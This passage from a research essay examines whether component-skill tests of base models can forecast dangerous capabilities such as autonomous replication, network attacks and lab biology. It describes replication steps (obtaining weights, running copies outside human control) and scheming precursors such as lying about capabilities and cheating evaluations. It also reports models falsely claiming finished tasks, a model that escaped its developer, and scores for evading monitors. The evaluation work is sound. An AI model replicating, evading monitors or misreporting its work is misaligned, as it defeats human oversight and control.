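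*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) skips the new training run and approximates its result by combining models already trained on other rewards. For example, if one of those models has a weight of one half and makes a word four times as likely as the original model does, PoEM doubles the word's probability before rescaling. It sets the weights by scoring a small sample of answers with the new reward. A check on held-out answers indicates in advance whether the existing models cover the new reward well enough. Most of the language experiments used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Like Duan's best predictor, PoEM needs earlier training runs from the same starting model, and a developer is unlikely to have one that rewarded a dangerous skill.

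### Forecasting what agents will do

Some forecasts concern the best models available at a future date rather than one model's training. In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted agents' benchmark scores for January 2026. It first extended the trend in the top models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. It then used the relationship between those ratings and benchmark scores to make its predictions.

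For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they forecast 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. The forecasts differ so much because better elicitation raises scores considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% with their own scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The two forecasts were closer, at 55% and 66%, for Cybench, a security benchmark where people had put less effort into elicitation.

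Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about six points below the higher forecast for January. That forecast was reasonably good, since the method's typical error for leading models was 9.5 points when Pimpale and colleagues tested it on past data from other benchmarks. They had worried that the forecast would be too low, because it didn't account for models that reason at length before answering.

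Developers can use a forecast like this to estimate when a capability will appear across the industry. But the trend combines gains from better pre-training, post-training and scaffolds, so they can't use it to predict whether the next training run will add that capability to a particular base model.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have scored a model's component skills on a natural task before reinforcement learning and then tested whether those scores improve the forecast of the model's gain. The closest experiments used artificial tasks. Qu used strings of digits, and Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared models with equal starting scores on invented biographies.

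A convincing study would need several base models that go through the same reinforcement learning, and some tasks that they never solve before training. It would have to compare forecasts based on component scores with simpler ones, including those based on full-solution support and the expected number of successful groups, and repeat the training runs to measure how much of the gain is predictable. The hardest part may be listing the skills. Qin's team could compare attempts with a single list of steps because most high-school problems have only one standard approach, usually with three or four steps, but there may be many ways to repair software or attack a network.

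## What have component tests of dangerous capabilities shown?

Evaluators have listed the component skills of some dangerous capabilities. One of the most detailed lists covers autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto new machines and the copies can spread further across the internet. This would be hard to reverse, because people would have to disable every copy.

### RepliBench and autonomous replication

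AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, covers four capabilities that the institute's researchers concluded a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining money or computing power, getting hold of its own weights, setting up a working copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running outside human control. The researchers identified these by adapting fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out what has to go wrong before a system fails. They divided the capabilities into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all, and ran them in isolated environments, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

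*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the seven frontier models tested. Its pass@10 was above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. The models did well on tasks with clearly defined interfaces, such as renting computing power. They struggled to set up lasting copies, and all failed a simulated identity check like those banks use.

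Pass@10 is a generous measure here. A model with a pass@10 of 50% on a task succeeds in only about 7% of single attempts. If it had to complete four such tasks in a row, with one independent attempt at each, it would succeed about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each task and a way to tell which had failed, it would succeed about 6% of the time. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how close the best model was to replicating.

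AISI concludes only that a model which can't perform all of these tasks probably can't replicate, because each task tests something that replication requires. This could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. AISI does not claim that a model which passes every test could replicate.

The argument from failure is logically stronger than the argument from success, but it can still be wrong, because a skill may be necessary for one route and not for another. For example, a model that took over other people's machines would not need to pass an identity check to rent machines. AISI allows for this by limiting its claim to the "model we are considering", meaning its own account of how replication would happen.

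A failed test also may not show that a model lacks the skill. Some models in the RepliBench tests said they had finished a task when they had done nothing. Others refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. A missing skill can also appear soon after a test. AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since its tests.

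### Precursory capabilities

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, proposed using "precursory capabilities", skills without which a certain action is impossible, as early thresholds. In their example, a thief who empties a vault has to be able to open locks, which takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. More basically, the thief has to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

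Pistillo and Stix propose arranging these skills in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They sketch the zones for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The first zone includes the system's ability to reason about itself. Later zones include reasoning about who oversees it, then lying about its capabilities, and finally cheating on evaluations without being noticed. Developers would report each precursory capability to a government institute such as AISI when they first found it, before releasing the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, adds that standards bodies should agree on the list of precursory capabilities, so that every developer tests for the same ones.

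According to Pistillo and Stix, Google DeepMind divided autonomy into two abilities in 2024, OpenAI into seven and Anthropic into eight. A shared list of abilities would make results easier to compare, but even a list that experts agreed on could leave something out.

The bigger difficulty is that few skills are strictly necessary. A thief who can't open locks might steal the combination or use explosives. Pistillo and Stix also say that a thief with locksmithing skills is "more effective" than one without them, which is a weaker claim than calling those skills necessary. If a skill merely helps, its absence doesn't show that a model is safe. Necessary skills, such as perceiving the vault, are often so common that finding them in a model gives almost no warning. A useful threshold must be a skill that is hard to do without and that models far from the dangerous capability don't have.

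### Counting steps in a whole attack

Testers can also give a model the whole task and record how far it gets. AISI does this with The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never completed all 32, so it would have scored zero if AISI had counted only full completions.

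Scoring by milestone also measures each skill under realistic conditions, because the model has to continue from its own earlier work. But if the model gets stuck, testers learn nothing about the steps it never reached. This happened in Cooling Tower, AISI's second range (a simulated network for practising attacks), which represents an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so, as AISI points out, its failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. A separate test of that skill would have been more informative.

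Models generally do better on component skills than on whole tasks. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that leading models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge and 20–40% in multi-step contests against an opponent. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes tests on 1,148 simulated networks, with objectives at three depths to show how far each attack got. The best model failed on nearly half of the networks even when testers gave it the layout, the relevant flaws and the passwords it needed. Because the model didn't have to find this information, most of the remaining difficulty was probably in carrying out a long plan. The models had only one attempt per network and an hour to finish, so some might have succeeded with more time.

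Tests of single skills have become less useful as models have mastered those skills. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, recommends adding tests of whole operations because models already score close to the maximum on many single-task benchmarks. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from both kinds of test for two successive OpenAI models.

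| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The newer model completed scenarios more than twice as often, although the older one already did well on two of the three groups of single tasks. One explanation is that small gains on each step multiply. If a scenario had eight independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 85% to just under 94% would raise the scenario success rate from 27% to 59%. Another is that GPT-6 Astra is better at planning and recovering from failures, which the scenarios test and the single tasks mostly don't. These scores can't separate the two explanations, partly because a model that already scores 100% on the single tasks could still improve without its score rising.

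The scores on evasion hardly changed, so weak evasion had probably not limited GPT-5.6 Sol in most scenarios. A tester who predicted the scenario score from the weakest component would have expected almost no improvement.

### Separate stages of laboratory work

Biology tests often follow the stages of laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes separate tests of models' ability to find genetic sequences, design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering), write laboratory instructions, and troubleshoot experiments.

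Models became good at these stages at different times. The first model to beat human experts at troubleshooting appeared in mid-2024, and the best later models scored almost 90% above the experts' average. Models began to write workable instructions in late 2024. In mid-2025 they first beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs, such as a photograph of a contaminated dish.

The plasmid test is the clearest case of models having a component skill but struggling with the full task. Models could find the right sequences in online databases, even when AISI didn't say which ones to look for, but they struggled to design a complete plasmid, partly because they put the sequences together in the wrong order. A tester who checked only whether they could find the sequences would have overestimated their ability to design plasmids.

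This gap may matter less for a person working with a model's help. Someone who knows the correct order needs only the sequences, and AISI's tests of instructions and troubleshooting measure advice that a person would then carry out. AISI also reports that novices could complete difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model caused the success, because more determined people may also have asked more questions. These tests are better evidence of how a model helps people than of whether it could do the whole job alone.

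### Did the parts give warning of the whole?

For replication and hacking, enough time has passed to compare component scores with what models did later. AISI kept using 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, and reports that the best model from early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were still better at the early stages of replication than the late ones. In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that models could complete a simplified form of replication from start to finish on deliberately weak test machines. The best models of early 2026 often succeeded, but those of mid-2025 almost never did.

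In hacking, no model could complete AISI's expert-level single exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. By then the single exercises were almost too easy to be useful, since Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, even under a tight token limit.

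AISI built harder networks in response. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models compromised the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

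In both fields, models did well on the component skills before they did well on the whole task, as the proposal to test component skills would predict. This order alone proves little, because if the skills really are necessary, models could hardly have completed the whole task first. A developer needs to know how long the delay usually is, and how often models score well on the components without going on to complete the whole task. The delay was roughly a year in both cases, but two cases from a period of rapid progress can't establish a rule. The replication test also covered fewer steps than RepliBench's list, so the two don't match exactly.

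This was also not a controlled test. Developers changed the models' size, pre-training and post-training together, so the improvement can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Scores on most hard benchmarks rose over the same period, so a test of advanced mathematics might have given about the same warning as a test of hacking skills.

The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview come closer to a comparison within one model. They show that further work on a model can substantially change how well it does on a whole attack. But AISI doesn't report what training was done between the checkpoints, and with ten attempts per network, some of the difference may be chance.

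In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 29 evaluation tasks and combined the results into three scores, for harmful motives, the ability to cause harm, and evading monitoring. They multiplied the scores together because a model that scores zero on any of them should pose little risk of loss of control. Then they tested the models in 400 simulated cases that required long sequences of actions. A case counted against a model if the model achieved the harmful goal and another model, acting as monitor, failed to notice.

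The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often each model did this, which is good evidence that inexpensive tests of component skills can help rank finished models. For particular scenarios the correlation was weaker, at 0.57, so the score explained about a third of the variation.

The result is a weaker test of whether anyone can list the right components, because the researchers built each scenario by combining one item from each of their three lists, and real attacks aren't designed to fit an evaluator's list. Two of the three scores also measure more than skill. A model may score badly in these scenarios because it is more willing to cause harm, which tests of its component skills would not reveal. The study also compares different models at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether a model's component scores predict its own later gains.

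### When a component is missing

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a component from a model to test part of the argument that a model lacking one is safe. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out text that could teach them dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they used a list of technical terms to choose which documents to drop, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A less strict version added a small language model as a second filter, which restored some harmless documents in the last stage of training.

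The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological threats, which don't measure whether a model could make a weapon. The answers are also easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing them the choices. Without the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

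Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Such suppression usually fails within a few hundred steps. One suppression method, circuit breaking, is meant to scramble a model's internal activity whenever a harmful topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which were not chosen to teach the missing biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

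The difference fits the distinction between hidden and missing skills. In Greenblatt's experiments with password-locked models, a single good example often restored most of a hidden skill. A component the model never learned takes much longer to teach. This somewhat supports Qu's view that a model with missing skills needs other training before reinforcement learning can help.

But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models saw in their original training. Olmo 3's mid-training stage used more than 300 times as many tokens, though on other subjects. A developer with that much data and computing power might restore the missing knowledge, intentionally or not. The experiment shows only that a small amount of later training doesn't easily fill this kind of gap.

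Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was far easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and put a passage containing the answer before each. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read and use them, so they now did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the passage, but every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with passages in the prompt.

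A test without documents or web access could therefore lead a developer to think that the model lacks a component that the finished model will look up. The tester should give the model the sources it will have in use. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could often find the same information that a model finds by searching, so the model may add little to what that person can do. This is less reassuring when the model works by itself.

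The missing component in this experiment was factual knowledge, which is easy to put in a prompt. Skills such as planning a long attack may be harder to supply that way. They may also be harder to filter out of the training data, because models can learn them from harmless text. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning or give the models a dangerous task to complete.

O'Brien's team tested models that had not had any instruction training, which is unusual. AISI, Irregular and Huang's team mainly tested finished models, and OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss also started from a finished model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers use component tests to get earlier signals. But none of the evaluations by AISI, Irregular, Huang's team or O'Brien's team reports both a model's component scores before reinforcement learning and its results on the whole task afterwards.

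## Should base models be tested for component skills before reinforcement learning?

No published study on natural tasks shows how much a base model's component scores would improve a forecast of what reinforcement learning will add. The tests might still be worth running before training if they cost little and the other ways of getting an early warning are worse.

### The case for testing early

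The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 shows why a forecast before training could be useful. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Monitoring everything takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches.

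Even a rough forecast could help a developer decide which runs need that much attention. We can't tell whether component tests would have changed OpenAI's estimate in July. The company has since adopted a simpler rule of monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol models. A company with that rule doesn't need a forecast to decide whether to monitor, but it may still need one to decide how strictly to isolate the training environment or whether to start the run.

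Component tests also take far less compute than a full training run, because the developer only has to sample from the model. Most of the effort goes into writing the tests. AISI's RepliBench uses 86 tasks to test one dangerous capability, though developers can reuse such tasks on later models.

Component tests may be most useful for showing which skills a model lacks. A developer can't tell from a score of zero on a whole attack which skills to watch. If component tests show that the model can do everything except write a working exploit, the developer can search the planned training data for exploit-writing and test again after the stage that includes it.

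### Does post-training hide skills?

Some people also want to test base models because post-training might teach a model to hide a skill without removing it. For example, a developer might reward a chess model for giving its human opponents a hard game and punish it whenever it wins. The finished model would lose nearly every game, so a simple test would rate it as a weak player. Yet it might have become better at chess during training, since losing narrowly takes skill. Testing the base model could reveal strength that a test of the finished model would miss.

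The usual reply is that post-training mostly strengthens the skills companies want, such as programming and acting as agents. In METR's experiment, for example, the released GPT-4 did far better than its base model. Base models tend to do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with careful prompts.

The worry is better founded for biological weapons and cybercrime, where a finished model may refuse or make little effort. But instead of going back to the base model, the developer can deal with refusals better by training a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions as well as it can and has had no training to refuse. OpenAI, for example, trained away gpt-oss's refusals and found skill that they had hidden. Base models also refuse harmful requests, as *Base LLMs refuse too* found when it tested them on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard collection.

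I̶t̶ seems right that a helpful-only model shows more than a base model does.

Testing a helpful-only model can't give a warning before post-training, because the model doesn't exist until afterwards. Such a model is also dangerous to keep, because it will try to do whatever anyone asks. A developer could compromise by lightly fine-tuning a copy of the base model to follow instructions, running the component tests on the copy and then deleting it. Avoiding refusals is a weak reason to test a base model, so the case for early testing has to rest on the early warning and the diagnosis.

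### Objections to the tests

Frontier models may already have most of the component skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. If its successor's base model passes every test of a single hacking skill, the tests can't show how much reinforcement learning will add. Astra's results come from a post-trained model, so they don't prove that base models already have these skills, but Irregular's nearly perfect scores on single tasks suggest that many tests will soon stop distinguishing between models.

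A tester can measure small differences in reliability. On a task with 100 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, and one that does so 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. In 1,000 attempts at a step, the tester would expect about ten failures from the first model and one from the second. The tester can also test skills in pairs or threes, where models fail more often. Both methods require more testing, and testing skills together is less simple than testing each one alone.

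The list of component skills may also be wrong. If it leaves out a necessary skill, a model can pass every test and still be unable to do the task, which causes a false alarm. If it includes a skill that another route to the task doesn't require, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. The best response is to write a separate list for each known route, ask several experts to look for more routes, and revise the lists after seeing where models fail on the whole task. These steps reduce the problem, but reinforcement learning may still find a route the experts missed.

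Base models also follow test instructions badly. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains that a base model can't be given a question alone, so testers usually put three or more solved examples, often up to eight or beyond, in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. The examples can solve this problem, but they may also teach the skill that the tester wants to measure. Testers can reduce this risk by taking the examples from an unrelated subject. They can also add some very easy questions in the same format to the test. If a model fails those, it probably has trouble with the format, and its failures on the hard questions are weak evidence that it lacks the skill being tested.

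The stages before and after reinforcement learning are no longer clearly separate. Mid-training can include instructions and worked reasoning, and developers run reinforcement learning more than once. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that models sometimes improve without a major new training run. A developer can deal with this by testing the model after mid-training and again before each major round of reinforcement learning, whether or not anyone still calls it a base model.

 

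### A five-step example

In a hypothetical, harmless task, a teacher emails a request for a class trip to a museum, and the model has to arrange it. A tester gives the model each step separately, with correct information from the earlier steps.

| Step | Success rate when tested alone |
|---|---|
| Find the date and class size in the email | 0.95 |
| Find a free slot in the museum's calendar | 0.90 |
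| Work out the total price | 0.92 |
| Choose trains that fit the slot | 0.60 |
| Write the confirmation | 0.97 |

The product of the five rates is about 0.46, so if errors are independent, the model should arrange about 46% of trips correctly. The lowest rate, which Qu uses to measure component coverage, is 0.60.

Now suppose the model tries the whole task 200 times and succeeds four times, or 2%. If every step worked as well within the task as it did alone, at most 5% + 10% + 8% + 40% + 3% = 66% of attempts would fail, so at least 34% would succeed, however the errors were distributed. A 2% success rate therefore means that either some step works worse inside the task than it does alone, or the task requires something that isn't on the list.

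The model might, for instance, choose good trains for the wrong day because it has lost track of the date, or book the trains before it has found a free slot. These are errors in combining the steps, and practising the weakest step would hardly help. Raising the success rate on trains from 60% to 95% would multiply the expected score by about 1.6, so the model would go from 2% to about 3% if it still had the same trouble combining steps. If it no longer had that trouble but was no better at the individual steps, it would reach about 46%.

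The developer can predict from this that reinforcement learning could improve the model a lot, mainly by teaching it to combine the steps. The training would also have some successes to reward, since about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one. Models in a similar position often improved in the controlled experiments, so it would be unwise to assume that this one will stay at 2%.

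But the model could finish well below 46% if it learns to combine the steps only partly, as Yuan's did, or well above 46% if it also gets better at choosing trains and learns to check its work. The developer doesn't know how much training either outcome would take, or whether training on other tasks would have the same effect.

A different score on the whole task would change the diagnosis. At 45%, the model would have no obvious trouble combining the steps, and most of the remaining gain would have to come from choosing better trains. At zero out of 200, the developer could still use the component scores to tell this model from a much weaker one, but wouldn't know whether training would ever produce a success to reward.

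### Three ways to get a warning

Besides testing component skills, a developer can have the model attempt the whole task many times, or briefly train it with reinforcement learning on a harmless task with a similar structure. If the dangerous task is a network attack, the harmless one might be a long software repair that also requires the model to explore an unfamiliar system, plan and recover from mistakes.

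Suppose one attempt at a five-step attack takes 10 million tokens, split equally among the steps. Testing each step 200 times would take 2 billion tokens. If the whole attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts, or 300 billion tokens, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A trial training run with 1,000 groups of 16 attempts, on a harmless task a tenth as long as the attack, would take 16 billion tokens plus the compute needed to update the model. These figures are illustrative and leave out the staff time needed to write component tests or build a suitable trial.

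| Procedure | Main cost | Likely cause of a false alarm | Likely cause of a missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Expert time to list the skills and write the tests | The model never learns to combine its skills | Training supplies a missing skill, or the model finds another route |
| Many attempts at the whole task | Computing, and a secure place to run the attack | The checker accepts a lucky or faulty solution, or training fails to build on rare successes | Successes are too rare to appear in the sample |
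| Trial run on a harmless task | Training, and designing a comparable task | The harmless task is easier to learn | The trial is too short, or the harmless task is harder to learn |

In Qu's experiment with three small models, the first two procedures would have failed in opposite ways. Component tests would have predicted gains for all three models, since each had learned both operations separately, but only one improved. Sampling the whole task would have failed to predict that model's improvement.

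Of the three, only a trial run measures how the model responds to training, but it can be misleading. A short trial can miss a skill that more training would produce, as the puzzle-world study showed. A successful trial is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how similar two tasks must be for the result to carry over. The trial may also make the model more dangerous, so a developer should run it on a copy. Yuan's team found, for example, that practice at combining string functions improved a model's score on an unrelated number puzzle.

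OpenAI did something like a trial in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to do smaller-scale training and evaluations first. It said it wanted to assess the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It did not describe the smaller runs as a way to forecast capabilities, though they could also serve that purpose.

A sensible first step is to have the model attempt the whole task a few hundred times. If some attempts succeed, the developer already has a useful forecast, and component tests mainly help to explain the failures. If none succeed, component tests are more valuable because they can distinguish a model that is nearly able to do the task from one that is far from it. The developer can then reserve the trial run for models that have the component skills but never complete the whole task. If the developer already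 has a trained version of the same base model, its gains are also worth checking, since these were the best predictor in Duan's study.

### What current frameworks require

The large developers' published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities have become less specific about how much a model might improve after a test. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped both in 2024. It instead required testers to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict exactly how large the buffer should be.

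The 2024 version also called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of post-training improvements. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and does not name in advance the evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. These deadlines depend on the calendar and on how Anthropic uses its models, so none requires a test just before reinforcement learning.

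Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, comes closer to the logic of component tests. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and defines each critical capability level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so. It sets "alert thresholds" below these levels to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Testers also try to give the model scaffolds and enough inference compute to match the systems people will probably build with it.

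Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it uses general benchmarks and other information about the model to check for important changes after each post-training run is complete. It may also test at other points, but these required checks come after the training whose effects component tests are meant to predict. Component scores could help Google set its alert thresholds. A model that has every component skill needed for a dangerous task but can't yet combine them may need a larger margin than one that lacks several, even if both score zero on the whole task.

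OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for which it serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving, and it adds safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. The assessment may take place at any stage, including during development. Other developers may choose different tests to meet the code.

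OpenAI also recognises that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't show that a model has it. Tests of component skills are of this kind when the capability truly requires those skills, which is what AISI aimed for in RepliBench.

OpenAI's newer guidelines concern reinforcement learning directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, the documents must cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring, another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. A component forecast would fit into such a document, since the reviewers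 need some idea of what the model might be able to do by the end of the run. None of the three companies' provisions described here requires one.

### Safety cases that argue from inability

A safety case can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm in question, regardless of who uses the model or what the model tries to do. Google uses this argument to accept models that have reached none of its thresholds, since such models shouldn't be capable of contributing much to a severe risk. Anthropic also accepts that an early safety case against sabotage by a model may rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities.

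A version based on component skills would run as follows:

1. Every plausible way of causing the harm requires a certain skill.
2. The model lacks that skill.
3. Nothing will give the model that skill while the safety case is in use.

Therefore, the model can't cause the harm while the safety case is in use.

Component tests support the second premise, provided that the testers tried hard to elicit the skill, but they don't support the first. In the museum example, a model that could never choose a suitable train would seem unable to arrange the trip, but the class could take a bus. If there are three ways to do a task and each requires a different skill, the model must lack all three skills to be unable to do it. A tester who is 90% sure that each skill is absent, with independent chances of error, should be only about 73% sure that the model lacks all three.

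The third premise is the hardest to defend before reinforcement learning. If a model is below Google's thresholds, Google accepts it for further development as well as for release, but further development can remove the inability that made the model acceptable. The developer therefore has to say what would end the case. OpenAI already records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. Component results could make those conditions specific. For example, a case that depends on the model's inability to write exploits could end when the developer adds exploit-writing to the training data, gives the model a tool that writes exploits, or measures a large improvement on the component test.

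A model that has all the component skills but can't combine them is a much weaker basis for a safety case. Reinforcement learning on combinations could remove this limitation, and in Cheng's experiment 50 composite questions were enough to improve a model's score significantly. If a base model passes every component test for a dangerous task, the developer should not rely on its failure at the whole task to argue that the coming run is safe. The safety case would have to rest on isolation, monitoring and evidence about how the model behaves, all in place before training starts.
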